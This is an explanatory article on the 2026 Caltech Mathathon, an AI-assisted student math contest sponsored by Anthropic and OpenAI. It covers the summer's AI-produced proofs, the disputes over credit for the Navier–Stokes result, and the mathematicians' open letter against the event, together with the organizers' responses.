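# The Caltech Mathathon of 2026 and its sponsorship by Anthropic and OpenAI

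## What were AI companies and mathematicians arguing about before the Mathathon?

The Caltech Mathathon was a contest that students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) planned in 2026. Teams would have 40 hours to work on unsolved math problems with AI models, using prepaid credits from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that build the models. Hundreds of mathematicians asked the organizers in an open letter to suspend the event, and OpenAI withdrew on September 10, 2026. The partner for a later version was the SAIR Foundation, which runs competitions in AI and mathematics.

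The Mathathon drew international protests, which is unusual for a student hackathon, a short event at which teams build something and show it to judges. That summer, AI models had settled several questions that had occupied mathematicians for decades. By the time OpenAI withdrew, two days after announcing a solution to one of the best-known problems in mathematics, mathematicians were already arguing with the companies about how they had obtained these results.

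### How a proof becomes accepted

An open problem is a mathematical question with no published, accepted answer. Settling one requires a proof, a step-by-step argument from established facts to the statement in question. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture that something always holds.

The process by which mathematicians accept a proof is slow and partly social. Authors normally post a preprint (a public draft that no journal has yet reviewed) and explain it in talks, where specialists look for gaps. They also send it to a journal, whose referees may take months or years to check a long argument. Mistakes still get through. Engel (2026), in *Complex structures on $S^6$*, points out that one of the summer's AI results contradicts a theorem that had been in the literature for nearly 30 years.

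Proofs can also be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them line by line. Mathematicians have built large libraries of definitions and proved theorems for it, but Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* explains that translating a research-level proof used to take specialists months or years. AI models now do it in hours or days. Lean will not compile an invalid proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. A Lean certificate also doesn't show whether the central idea came from somebody else's paper, or give human readers an argument they can follow.

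### From the unit distance problem to the six-sphere

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* described it as a general-purpose model that the company had been testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. The proof was correct, but the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that it contained ideas very similar to published ones, without credit. She said this would be "professional malpractice" in a human who knew the earlier work.

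Checking went more smoothly for a July result. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra question from 1939. Anthropic's model Claude Fable had found the counterexample, which fitted into a tweet. Fortune (2026) reported that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning.

On August 1 OpenAI released ten results in fields from sphere packing to quantum complexity. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000, based on the company's own prices for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An internal version of its next model, Astra, had produced the arguments and then the Lean certificates, and people had prepared the manuscripts with the model's help. The company took responsibility for correctness and argued that putting human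 names on a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced.

The dispute was about credit for earlier work. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, which the AI-generated proof presented as new. He called the pattern systematic and said that it "points to research misconduct." The headline attributes the charge to "experts", but Miller is the only one in the article who makes it in those words. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge objected to the publicity for the result in his field, the existence of a group that is not "sofic" (one that simpler groups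 cannot approximate in a certain way). The result combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these in the manuscript, but that the publicity ignored them. OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement, promised small updates to the paper and said that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. All ten proofs had Lean certificates, which have no bearing on either complaint.

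Three weeks later, on August 23, Alpöge announced that Claude had shown that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a consistent way of labelling its points locally with triples of complex numbers. Heinz Hopf had raised the question in 1947. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University told Kakaes, in the Quanta Magazine column *Transformation*, that the 108-page manuscript was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check." Alpöge agreed that the write-up was bad.

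Other people then made the result usable. Philip Engel of the University of Illinois Chicago posted a clearer account on August 27, and at about the same time Boris Alexeev, a researcher at the rival company OpenAI, formalized the result in Lean. On September 24, Bischoff and Howlett still called the result unverified in *AI solves 79-year-old math mystery of six-dimensional spheres*, though they also reported the Lean proof and an emerging consensus that the construction was plausible. That caution is now out of date, since the October paper *Combs and complex structures on the six-sphere* (2026) starts from the construction, credits Engel with a self-contained proof that he verified independently, and treats Hopf's question as answered.

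### The Navier–Stokes announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. For a fluid of constant density with velocity *u*, pressure *p* and viscosity (internal friction) ν, they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  ∇·u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side contains friction, pressure and *f*, an external force such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time, which they call blowup or a singularity. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Before September 2026, only one of the seven had been solved.

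The official formulation lets a solver prove any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, smooth solutions always exist without an external force, in unbounded space (A) and in periodically repeating space (B). Under statements C and D, some smooth force and smooth starting flow lead to breakdown in those same two settings. On September 8, OpenAI announced proofs of C and D, with a Lean formalization, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A follow-up paper, *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), restates the main theorem: for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, confined to a bounded region of space and time, and a solution that is smooth until time 1, when it becomes singular at a single point. The fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite.

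The hard part is keeping the force smooth. One can easily write down a flow that blows up and define *f* as whatever is left over from the other terms, but then *f* will generally blow up too. In OpenAI's solution, a vortex spirals inward and stretches long and thin as it speeds up. The separate terms of the equation become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

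Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed this approach. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions, or "layers", into a cascade that becomes singular. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but the combined force was rough.

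Some specialists regard the use of a force, *f*, as a loophole. Most specialists write the problem without *f*, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, and it is unclear whether the method extends to that case. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett wrote that the proof still appears eligible for the prize. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official problem description, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled the problem was solved and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The prize problem as written is therefore solved, but the version without a force remains open. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize money.

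By OpenAI's account, the work began on September 1, when its researchers heard a rumor that two Millennium problems had been resolved. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. The agents were copies of a new internal model that could run code and read a stored version of the internet. Nearly 100 agents produced a blowup for the unforced Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The successful group, which had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started. The Lean version took another 17 hours. Throughout, OpenAI's researchers carried useful ideas from one group of agents to another. In *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Dan Roberts of OpenAI compares this role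 to a bumble bee's when speaking to Metz.

The cost is less certain than the hours. OpenAI published token counts but no dollar figure, though its executives spoke to reporters of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. In *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges*, Kahn (2026) calculated a cost of about $2 million from a remark at the company's briefing that the effort took at least 1,000 times as much computing as earlier $2,000 results. He also reported an outside estimate of $22.5 million, based on what OpenAI charges for Astra. The widely repeated figure of over $22 million is therefore an outside estimate of what a customer would pay, not a cost that OpenAI reported. The programmer Simon Willison estimated $15 million by applying Astra's public rate to all 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote across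 every problem. At that rate, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

The rumor came from work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Just before midnight on September 7, hours ahead of OpenAI, Buckmaster published their results and a statement explaining how they got them. The two had spent about a year trying to extend Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method to smooth forces, with help from Claude and from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On August 15 they obtained blowup for the forced Euler equations, and by August 22 they had checked it in Lean. They did not have the full Navier–Stokes result. They had wanted more time to make the proofs readable, and Buckmaster apologized that one of the papers "can only be described as AI slop."

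Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had started only after word of this work reached it. He said that in calls on September 6, the company proposed that he publish the Navier–Stokes result under his own name and acknowledge its model. He also said that in those calls Sébastien Bubeck, who led the OpenAI project, wanted Alpöge left off because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Buckmaster wrote that when he said he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations circulating against him false and inflammatory. OpenAI says it got in touch to offer a simultaneous release and to recognize the pair's priority.

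The more serious question was whether the drafts Buckmaster had typed into Codex had ended up in OpenAI's model. He wrote that he did not know, and that "I am not accusing anyone of anything." OpenAI said on September 8 that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. In a statement a day later, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. That period covers the August breakthrough but not the earlier months of the project.

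Comparing the proofs does not settle the question either. Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different methods from the pair's, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar one, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Some similarity is to be expected because both teams drew on the same published papers from Madrid. No public evidence shows that OpenAI used the drafts, but both sides accept that a rumor about other people's unfinished research set off OpenAI's effort.

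### Credit, checking and the purpose of solving problems

Mathematicians have long faced scooping, in which someone publishes a result first while others are known to be close to finishing it. In September, the speed and money available for scooping increased. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the most prominent living mathematicians, warned in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that even a rumor could now trigger a massive AI effort, and that researchers might respond by no longer sharing promising ideas. Authorship was also unsettled. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and remarked that a paper with OpenAI as its author was described in its own text as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

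The dispute over checking was as much about who had to do the work as about whether the results were correct. Lean had made it much harder to doubt the six-sphere theorem, but Abouzaid said that the effort to digest the proof had only begun. That effort fell to people who had not produced the proof. Ilka Agricola of the University of Marburg complained to Bischoff and Howlett that companies do not disclose how many prompts or how much human adjustment a result required, and then leave verification to the mathematical community. The Navier–Stokes manuscript was 166 pages long, and specialists were still working through the same material in November, when *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) appeared.

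Both reflected a disagreement about what open problems are for. OpenAI presented its results as a measure of its models' progress and as a help to science, and it could point to five papers by mathematicians that followed from the unit distance disproof. Engel told Kakaes that without AI "maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer" about the six-sphere. Tao argued that an open problem is valuable because of the attempts people make on it, including the failed ones, which companies rarely publish. He compared AI solutions to machines that lift the weights for you at the gym, and wrote that an "indiscriminate strip-mining of open problems" could destroy the conditions in which new techniques and new mathematicians develop. On September 3, before the announcement, he described how a company might solve Navier–Stokes with enormous computing power, keep the search private, and add almost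 nothing to mathematics, in a thread collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week AI*.

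## What did the Mathathon ask participants to do, and what did its sponsors provide?

On September 1, the front page of the student organizers' website, Caltech Mathathon (2026), invited participants to solve an open problem in 40 hours, with more than $1 million in AI credits available. It cited that summer's unit distance disproof, non-sofic group and complex structure on the six-sphere as examples of AI's "groundbreaking progress in pure math". The organizers marked the six-sphere result as unverified, although a Lean version had appeared a few days earlier.

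AI credits are prepaid use of a company's models, valued in dollars at the company's own prices. Teams could spend the $1 million in credits only on those models, so it was neither prize money nor a budget for running the event.

### The organizers and their reasons

In Learning Curve's *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*, Jeff Young, who hosts a podcast on AI and education, describes the organizers as a group of Caltech undergraduates. A Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting, 凤凰网's *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造“垃圾数学”* (2026), says only that many of them were undergraduates. The front page gave no names, student club or faculty adviser.

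Caltech's role is also unclear. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) said that Caltech would host the event. The front page listed the campus as the venue and a Caltech email address as the contact, but it did not list the institute among the event's supporters. These details are consistent with either a student activity on campus or an official program.

The organizers wanted to find out how much AI can shorten the path from a first idea to a peer-reviewed publication. They also wanted to answer the question "What is the role of a mathematician when AI can solve conjectures faster?"

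The organizers could learn little about the speed of research from the contest, because every team would have AI and there would be no teams without it for comparison. Any answer that included peer review would also come long after the weekend. They could learn more about the role of mathematicians, since they planned to have experts question each team about what it had understood. But they assumed in their wording that AI solves conjectures faster than people do, which the signatories of the open letter disputed.

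After the letter appeared, the organizers gave a more personal reason, writing that such events help young people keep their hope and their enthusiasm for mathematics at a confusing time, according to 凤凰网. They added that they had never run an event on this scale.

### From application to second round

Teams had to apply, and the organizers planned to admit a hundred. They wrote on the front page that they were assembling "the top math talent worldwide", but listed no eligibility conditions or team size there. According to 凤凰网, the application page instead described the event as a place for young mathematicians to practice using AI responsibly, in ways that add to human understanding. The signatories of the open letter expected many participants to be undergraduates.

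The Mathathon's format resembled that of an ordinary student hackathon, with mathematical research in place of software projects. Caltech's annual hackathon, Hacktech, lasts 36 hours and takes teams of one to four. It drew more than 400 people from over 60 universities in 2025. The Mathathon would have been about the same length and, with a hundred teams of up to four people, about the same size.

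Each team would receive access to frontier models, the most capable AI models available at the time. The front page set a broad task, to "solve open conjectures and build new mathematical theories." It did not list problems or explain whether teams would bring their own. A team could have picked a problem that specialists were about to settle, which created a risk of scooping. If the organizers had drawn up a list with people in each field, it could have steered teams away from such problems.

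October 9–11 ran from Friday to Sunday. If the 40 hours had begun at 6 p.m. on Friday, they would have ended at 10 a.m. on Sunday. The teams would then have defended their results before "leading mathematicians", whom the page did not name. At 15 minutes each, a hundred defenses would take 25 hours, so the organizers would have needed several panels working at once, with members who together knew every field the teams had chosen.

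The panels' job was to assess how well the teams understood their results. This is a sensible test in a contest where a model may have written the whole argument, and it sets the Mathathon apart from a race to produce proofs. But it does not establish that a proof is correct, because a team can explain an argument well even if it has a gap, and a panel is unlikely to find a subtle gap in an afternoon. Lean could have helped, but the front page did not mention it.

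The organizers dealt with this problem by planning two rounds of prizes. The first, at the event, would go to the most promising and best-explained results. The second would be awarded after mathematicians had had time to verify the results. The front page didn't list the size of the prizes or a date for the second round, and it described the people who would do the checking only as "the math community". Mathematicians had complained that summer about this division of labor, in which some people produce results and leave others to check them.

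By September 10, 凤凰网 was reporting that teams with promising and clearly explained submissions would advance to a second round, with six months and additional credits to continue their research. Either the organizers had changed the plan since September 1 or the front page had left out this further research. Six months is a far more realistic period than 40 hours for checking and writing up a research result. For the teams that advanced, it would also have made the 40 hours more like a selection round.

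### Publication, disclosure and ownership

According to the signatories of the open letter, the rules did not require participants to post their results on arXiv, the server where mathematicians put their preprints. A team could therefore have won a prize on Sunday without releasing a paper. The second round of prizes gave teams some reason to publish, since other mathematicians can't verify a result they can't read. Teams with no hope of a second prize lacked that incentive, and their claims might have circulated without a paper for specialists to check.

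The organizers were interested in how quickly AI can get an idea to peer-reviewed publication, but they set no publication rule. To measure this, they would have had to ask teams to submit papers and then follow those papers through review.

The front page did not require teams to publish their prompts or to explain which steps came from a person and which from a model. It also had no terms on who would own a result, whether a sponsor could announce it, or what a sponsor could do with the text teams typed into its models. Within days, Buckmaster's questions about his Codex drafts made the handling of such text a practical concern for anyone working on an unpublished proof.

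### Was it the first?

The organizers' description of the event as "the first hackathon ever devoted to research level mathematics" is doubtful if taken literally. *Join A Free, All-online, Non-competitive Mathathon Organized Around Some Open Problems* (Read, 2018) had already used the same name for a similar idea. It invited amateurs and students to a "math hackathon" on "real, if relatively easy," problems, mostly geometric, whose answers nobody knew.

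Thirteen people from India, the Middle East, England, Canada and the United States joined that weekend, but most dropped out. Four stayed active and two or three others watched, according to HackerNoon's *The story of a public cooperative mathathon*, which says they solved "some very real problems." The problems had been unsolved, but the organizer considered them fairly easy, and a professional mathematician might not call them research-level.

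First Proof, released in February 2026, was a closer precedent in difficulty. Mohammed Abouzaid and other mathematicians published ten research-level problems and gave companies and amateurs about a week to try them with AI. The mathematicians had already solved the problems and withheld the answers, which let them judge the attempts. Scientific American described the results as lukewarm, with a few valid solutions, and reported that the team was planning a second round with tighter controls. First Proof tested AI models, though, and had no venue or teams in residence.

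The organizers could fairly have made the narrower claim that neither earlier event brought a hundred teams together in one place to work on research-level problems with frontier models. The event's size mattered more to the dispute that followed than whether it was the first, because a hundred teams could produce a hundred claimed proofs in one weekend, while thirteen volunteers with easy problems make little work for anyone else.

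### The supporters and the change of date

On September 1 the Caltech Mathathon site listed ten supporters: Anthropic first, then DARPA expMath, Cognition, Conway, Oratomic, 8VC, dmodel, Normal, Extraordinary and Conjectures.io. Cognition makes an AI agent for programming, and 8VC is a venture capital firm. OpenAI was not listed, although two of the three results on the front page were its own. The page did not list what each supporter had given. Anthropic was the only leading developer of frontier models among the ten, so it probably supplied most of the credits, but meals, prizes and any travel would have required cash.

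The only government program among the supporters is expMath (short for "Exponentiating Mathematics"), which DARPA, the research agency of the US military, started in 2025 to speed up progress in pure mathematics. It aims to develop an AI "co-author" that can propose useful intermediate statements and prove them. Researchers in the program work on breaking hard problems into lemmas, the smaller results from which a proof is built, and on translating between ordinary mathematical writing and formal languages such as Lean. These aims are close to those of the organizers, whose contest has people and models work on open problems together. It is unclear from the list of supporters whether expMath contributed money, advice or only its name.

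Within about a week, the plan had changed. The open letter, published on September 9 according to 凤凰网, gave the starting date as October 30, three weeks later than the original, and listed both Anthropic and OpenAI as suppliers of credits totaling $2 million. OpenAI became a public sponsor after September 1 and withdrew on September 10, so its public sponsorship lasted at most nine days, though it may have agreed to take part before the organizers updated the site.

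The reason for the new date is undocumented. The signatories wrote that people at Caltech and elsewhere had already taken their concerns to the organizers, and that some had suggested ways to restructure the event. The organizers might have wanted time to respond, or they might equally have needed it to bring in a second large sponsor or to recruit teams.

The organizers also described the event's purpose in a new way. McKay (2026), in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech ‘Mathathon’*, reported on September 11 that teams would compete over the single question of how people can use AI responsibly and understand more mathematics as a result. The teams' task was still to work on an unsolved problem, according to 凤凰网, and the question described what the organizers hoped to learn from that work. This question differs noticeably from the one the signatories had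 quoted from the site only days before, which was about AI solving conjectures faster.

### What $20,000 in credits would buy

Each team was to receive $20,000 in credits, so a hundred teams account for the whole $2 million. The original sum of just over $1 million would have given each team a little more than $10,000. The total roughly doubled when OpenAI joined, which suggests that the two companies may have contributed about $1 million each, but McKay wrote that the split was unclear.

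The value of the credits depends on the price of tokens. Willison's estimate for OpenAI's Millennium effort, $15 million for 300 billion tokens, implies a public rate for Astra of $50 per million tokens written. At that rate one team could buy

$20,000 ÷ $50 per million = 400 million tokens.

This is an upper limit for Astra, because companies also charge for the text that a model reads, and Anthropic's credits would have bought Claude at Anthropic's own prices. At roughly a thousand tokens per page, the limit comes to 400,000 pages. A team could have read only a tiny part of that in a weekend, so it would have had to let the models discard most of their own attempts.

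A team could not have spent its $20,000 in credits by chatting with one copy of a model, either. If a copy writes 100 tokens per second, it would produce 14.4 million tokens in 40 hours, worth $720. A team would have had to run about 28 copies nonstop to use all the credits. The credits would therefore have paid for a small version of what OpenAI had done that month.

Here is how one team's budget compares with the costs of OpenAI's recent results:

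| Work | Cost at token prices | Multiple of one team's credits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ten results of August 1 | about $2,000 | 0.1 |
| One Mathathon team | $20,000 | 1 |
| All 100 Mathathon teams | $2 million | 100 |
| Navier–Stokes, calculated by Kahn from a remark at OpenAI's briefing | about $2 million | 100 |
| Navier–Stokes, 130 billion tokens at Astra's public rate | $6.5 million | 325 |
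| Navier–Stokes, outside estimate reported by Kahn | $22.5 million | 1,125 |

The often-repeated claim that the Navier–Stokes run cost about 1,100 times as much as a team would have had relies on the highest of these estimates. The ratio based on token counts is 325. Either way, a single team could not have repeated that search. The hundred teams together could have bought 40 billion tokens, a little under a third of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes, but they would have used them on many different problems. OpenAI's staff had also passed ideas between groups of agents, while teams competing for prizes would have had little reason to share theirs.

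The August results are a more relevant comparison, because one team's credits would have paid for that whole batch ten times over, including the non-sofic group the organizers cited on their front page. OpenAI had advantages the teams would have lacked, including an unreleased model and staff mathematicians. The teams also could not have known in advance which problems could be solved for so little money. But at these prices, the offer to solve an open problem in 40 hours was realistic for at least some problems, and some of the hundred teams might well have proved a new theorem at Caltech.

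## What did the open letter object to, and how did the organizers answer?

The open letter appeared on Wednesday, September 9, the day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. The signatories described a pattern they had watched for several months and did not mention the proof. Some of them had already argued with the organizers in private, so the dispute over the contest began before the announcement. Judging by the links in Learning Curve's episode notes, Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians write about AI, published both the letter and the organizers' reply, "A response from Mathathon", on September 10.

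### Who wrote it and who signed it

The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* has no named author. The signatures are in chronological order and the first four are from Caltech PhD students, so the letter probably began among Caltech's graduate students. 凤凰网 attributed it to current and former Caltech mathematicians, which fits only the start of the list. Nine of the first twelve signatories were at Caltech, including one professor, Antoine Song, but the next 23 were all at other institutions, from Cambridge and Karlsruhe to Toronto and Beirut.

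The best known of these early signatories is Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist and a director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn, who signed 34th. Francesco Fournier-Facio, who had objected to OpenAI's publicity for the non-sofic group, signed 23rd. By September 12, the reported total was 771 signatories.

Anyone in the Caltech community could sign the letter, including undergraduates in any subject, staff researchers and members of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the space research center that Caltech runs for NASA. Members of the mathematical research community could also sign, from PhD students upward. Mathematics undergraduates at other universities could not, although the organizers were looking for teams worldwide. The 771 signatures are therefore not a count of research mathematicians, and they do not measure how many people read the letter and disagreed with it.

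Seventeen of the first 35 signatories were PhD students or postdocs (researchers on short contracts after a doctorate), so at least at the start, the letter was not just senior professors telling younger people what to do.

### The demand and the tone of the reply

The signatories asked the organizers first to suspend the event and then to "give up this harmful enterprise entirely." They said the wording was harsher because earlier talks had failed. Some of them had proposed ways to restructure the Mathathon, and they called the organizers' responses "inadequate and unacceptable." They did not describe the proposals or the responses, so an outsider can't tell whether the organizers had rejected modest changes or had been asked to run a different event.

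The organizers replied within a day. In the passages that 凤凰网 relayed from Business Insider, they wrote that they had not meant to cause such a stir and were grateful for all the feedback. Their tone there was friendly and they admitted inexperience, but they did not concede the argument or address the signatories' concerns one by one. Their published plans better show how they could have answered most of those concerns.

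Before discussing the Mathathon, the signatories criticized the AI companies. They wrote that mathematicians not only prove theorems but also explain their methods in talks, train students and postdocs, and take care not to scoop a colleague who is almost finished. In the signatories' view, the companies did none of this because they wanted the prestige of a new result and had little interest in the health of the field. The signatories called this research misconduct and linked to Scientific American's report of Stephen Miller's accusation. They applied the charge to "AI companies" in general, and so to Anthropic, but Miller's complaint was about OpenAI's August results and does not support a charge against Anthropic.

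They then predicted that the Mathathon would make the same problems worse. That prediction needs separate evidence, because students would have produced the results at Caltech and, the organizers implied, mathematicians from outside the companies would have judged them.

### Who would check the results?

The first of the five concerns was "slop mathematics", the critics' name for hastily produced AI-generated mathematics that others must check and explain. The signatories argued that undergraduates may lack the expertise to verify what a model gives them, and that the rules did not require anyone to post a result on arXiv. Specialists would then have to check the results in the following weeks and months, as they had already been doing for the companies' results without pay or credit.

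The organizers' plan supports this prediction. On the Caltech Mathathon site, they left the checking to "the math community" and, at least on the front page, offered the checkers nothing in return. Delaying the second round of prizes would have kept the organizers from rewarding a false proof, but the proof would have been just as hard to check.

The amount of work would have depended on how many claimed proofs became public. If a specialist needs one week to check each proof, a hundred would take about two years of one person's working time, and ten would take ten weeks. The oral defense might have reduced the number, because the panels could have stopped teams that did not understand their own arguments. The teams that advanced would have had six months to find their own mistakes. But the defense would have kept bad proofs from becoming public only if the rejected teams kept quiet, and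 the organizers had published no rule against announcing a rejected proof on social media.

The complaint that teams weren't required to post their proofs on arXiv is less convincing than it first seems. Such a rule would have given specialists a text to examine instead of a rumor, but it could also have left them with up to a hundred hurried preprints in one weekend, which is close to what the signatories feared. Requiring teams to submit a Lean version of every claimed proof would have served specialists better, and the teams would have had credits to spend on it. Specialists would then have had to do only the checking that Lean can't do.

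The signatories wrote that mathematicians are "compelled to step in" after each announcement. The Purdue University mathematician Thomas Sinclair disagrees that anyone is obliged to do this work. In *Free Inquiry in Mathematics* (2026), he argues that anyone may offer a mathematical idea, produced by any means, but nobody is entitled to have it accepted without adequate evidence, and nobody has to spend a month untangling a stranger's manuscript. On this view, whoever posts a badly explained proof is responsible for clarifying it.

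Sinclair's answer is a good one for an obscure problem that a student team picked, since few people would need to know whether the proof was right. It helps less with a famous problem, because a mathematician who has spent three years on a question can't ignore a claim that somebody has settled it. Specialists worked through the six-sphere manuscript despite its poor writing because their own research depended on the answer.

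### What would the sponsors gain?

The second concern was corporate influence. The signatories argued that events like the Mathathon give AI companies financial and social leverage over mathematics, and that the companies' goals do not necessarily match those of science. They wanted mathematicians to engage critically with the companies and their tools, and doubted that this would happen at the Mathathon. They also said the companies would take credit for the work of talented undergraduates and would care only whether Claude or ChatGPT had proved "the most flashy result".

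Some of this follows from the credits, which teams could spend only on the sponsors' own models. Any theorem proved at the event would therefore also have advertised a sponsor's product, and with two sponsors, the event would have invited comparisons between them. The organizers had published nothing about whether a sponsor could announce a team's result, so the signatories could assume that sponsors would be allowed to.

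However, the organizers had mathematicians judge the entries, and the first prizes were meant for promising, well-explained results. A flashy theorem that its team could not explain should have done badly under those criteria. If the sponsors had wanted only headlines, they could have gotten them for less money through their own staff's work, as the August results had shown.

The signatories named only Anthropic and OpenAI, although DARPA and the venture capital firm 8VC were also listed as supporters and have interests of their own. This suggests that the two companies' recent conduct bothered the signatories more than outside money in general.

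Rule changes would have addressed this concern less than any of the others. Even if the organizers had barred sponsors from publicizing results without a team's consent, or let teams spend the money on any model, the sponsors would still have had the influence that comes with donating $2 million in AI credits. The student organizers had no obvious way to replace that sum. Anyone most worried about this influence therefore had good reason to ask for a suspension instead of a redesign.

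### Can anyone understand a result in 40 hours?

The third concern was that forty hours are too few to understand, solve and communicate a problem in any depth, and most researchers would agree. The signatories added that the "industrialized production" of mathematics at such speed adds no value to the field.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's experience that week supports them. The two professionals had worked on their problem for about a year, and more than two weeks after they checked their Euler result in Lean, Buckmaster still thought one of the papers was slop. A team of undergraduates with a new problem and one weekend had little reason to expect to do better.

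The signatories did not mention the oral defense, which required teams to understand their work in order to win, or the second round. If the signatories were right about the 40 hours, many teams would have failed, and everyone present would have learned something about the limits of this way of working. The second round would have given the better teams additional credits and six months, a more normal amount of time. Most of the hundred teams would presumably not have reached it, and their time would have ended on Sunday.

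This dispute reflects a disagreement about whether understanding has to come before a proof or can follow it. András Juhász, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that anyone can study a checkable, readable proof from a model and any new techniques in it. People can then generalize the proof, as they do with proofs by other people.

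The six-sphere is a fair test of Juhász's argument. Understanding did follow the proof quickly, with Engel's clearer account coming four days after Claude's manuscript and other mathematicians building on the construction by October. But Engel is an expert who chose to spend his time on a result of great interest, and a hundred student teams could not have counted on similar help for each of their proofs. Juhász's argument also applies only to proofs that people can read, and the signatories expected the Mathathon's proofs to be unreadable.

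### Does AI solve conjectures faster?

The fourth concern was misinformation about research. The organizers had asked about the role of mathematicians once AI can solve conjectures faster. The signatories wrote that the claim in this question "appears both motivated and empirically dubious".

Later events have weakened this objection more than the others. It was already doubtful in September, because a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood for 80 years, and OpenAI's agents had reached their Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, often called the most famous open problem in mathematics. Learning Curve lists the New York Times article about that proof as background to the Mathathon story.

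The signatories had some reason for doubt when they wrote. The companies rarely published their failures, so nobody outside knew how many conjectures a model had tried without success. The models also started from decades of published work, which makes "88 hours" a poor measure of how long the solution took. These are good arguments against AI being faster on every problem, but the organizers' question depended only on its being faster on some. University mathematicians who were not involved in the contest have since agreed that it is. Juhász writes that AI has surpassed human problem-solving in some areas. According to Sinclair, professional mathematicians have lost the near-monopoly on significant new mathematics that they had held for 150 years.

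The signatories had a stronger argument about what research is. A student who read the organizers' question might have concluded that a mathematician's job is to solve conjectures and that the job was now gone. The front page also mentioned building new theories, but its headline was an invitation to solve an open problem. The organizers later stressed responsible use and understanding in their description of the event, which is much of what the signatories wanted on this point, though the organizers may not have written it in response to them.

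The narrow picture came from mathematicians themselves, who had established the measure of success that the companies used. Until recently, Juhász writes, most mathematicians admired problem-solving above theory-building, and the older the problem, the better. Solving a famous 100-year-old problem was the high point of a career and almost guaranteed publication in a top journal. It was only after AI began to solve such problems that he noticed the view spreading that they had been stand-ins for theory all along. He expects that AI may soon be good at theory too.

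### What would it do to young mathematicians?

The signatories' fifth concern was for the participants. They wrote that mathematicians do not agree on how to judge AI-generated results or how to deal with AI companies, so a student who took part in an event so closely tied to Anthropic and OpenAI might suffer for it later. They concluded that the Mathathon exploited people at the very beginning of their careers.

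The lack of agreement was evident that same week, when mathematicians were arguing about the authorship of the Navier–Stokes paper. The predicted damage to reputations depended on how other mathematicians would behave, and the signatories were among them. The first 35 included 15 professors, who often admit PhD students and hire postdocs. By publicly calling the Mathathon harmful, the signatories made it riskier to list the event on a CV. They could have lowered that risk by promising to judge participants on their work alone.

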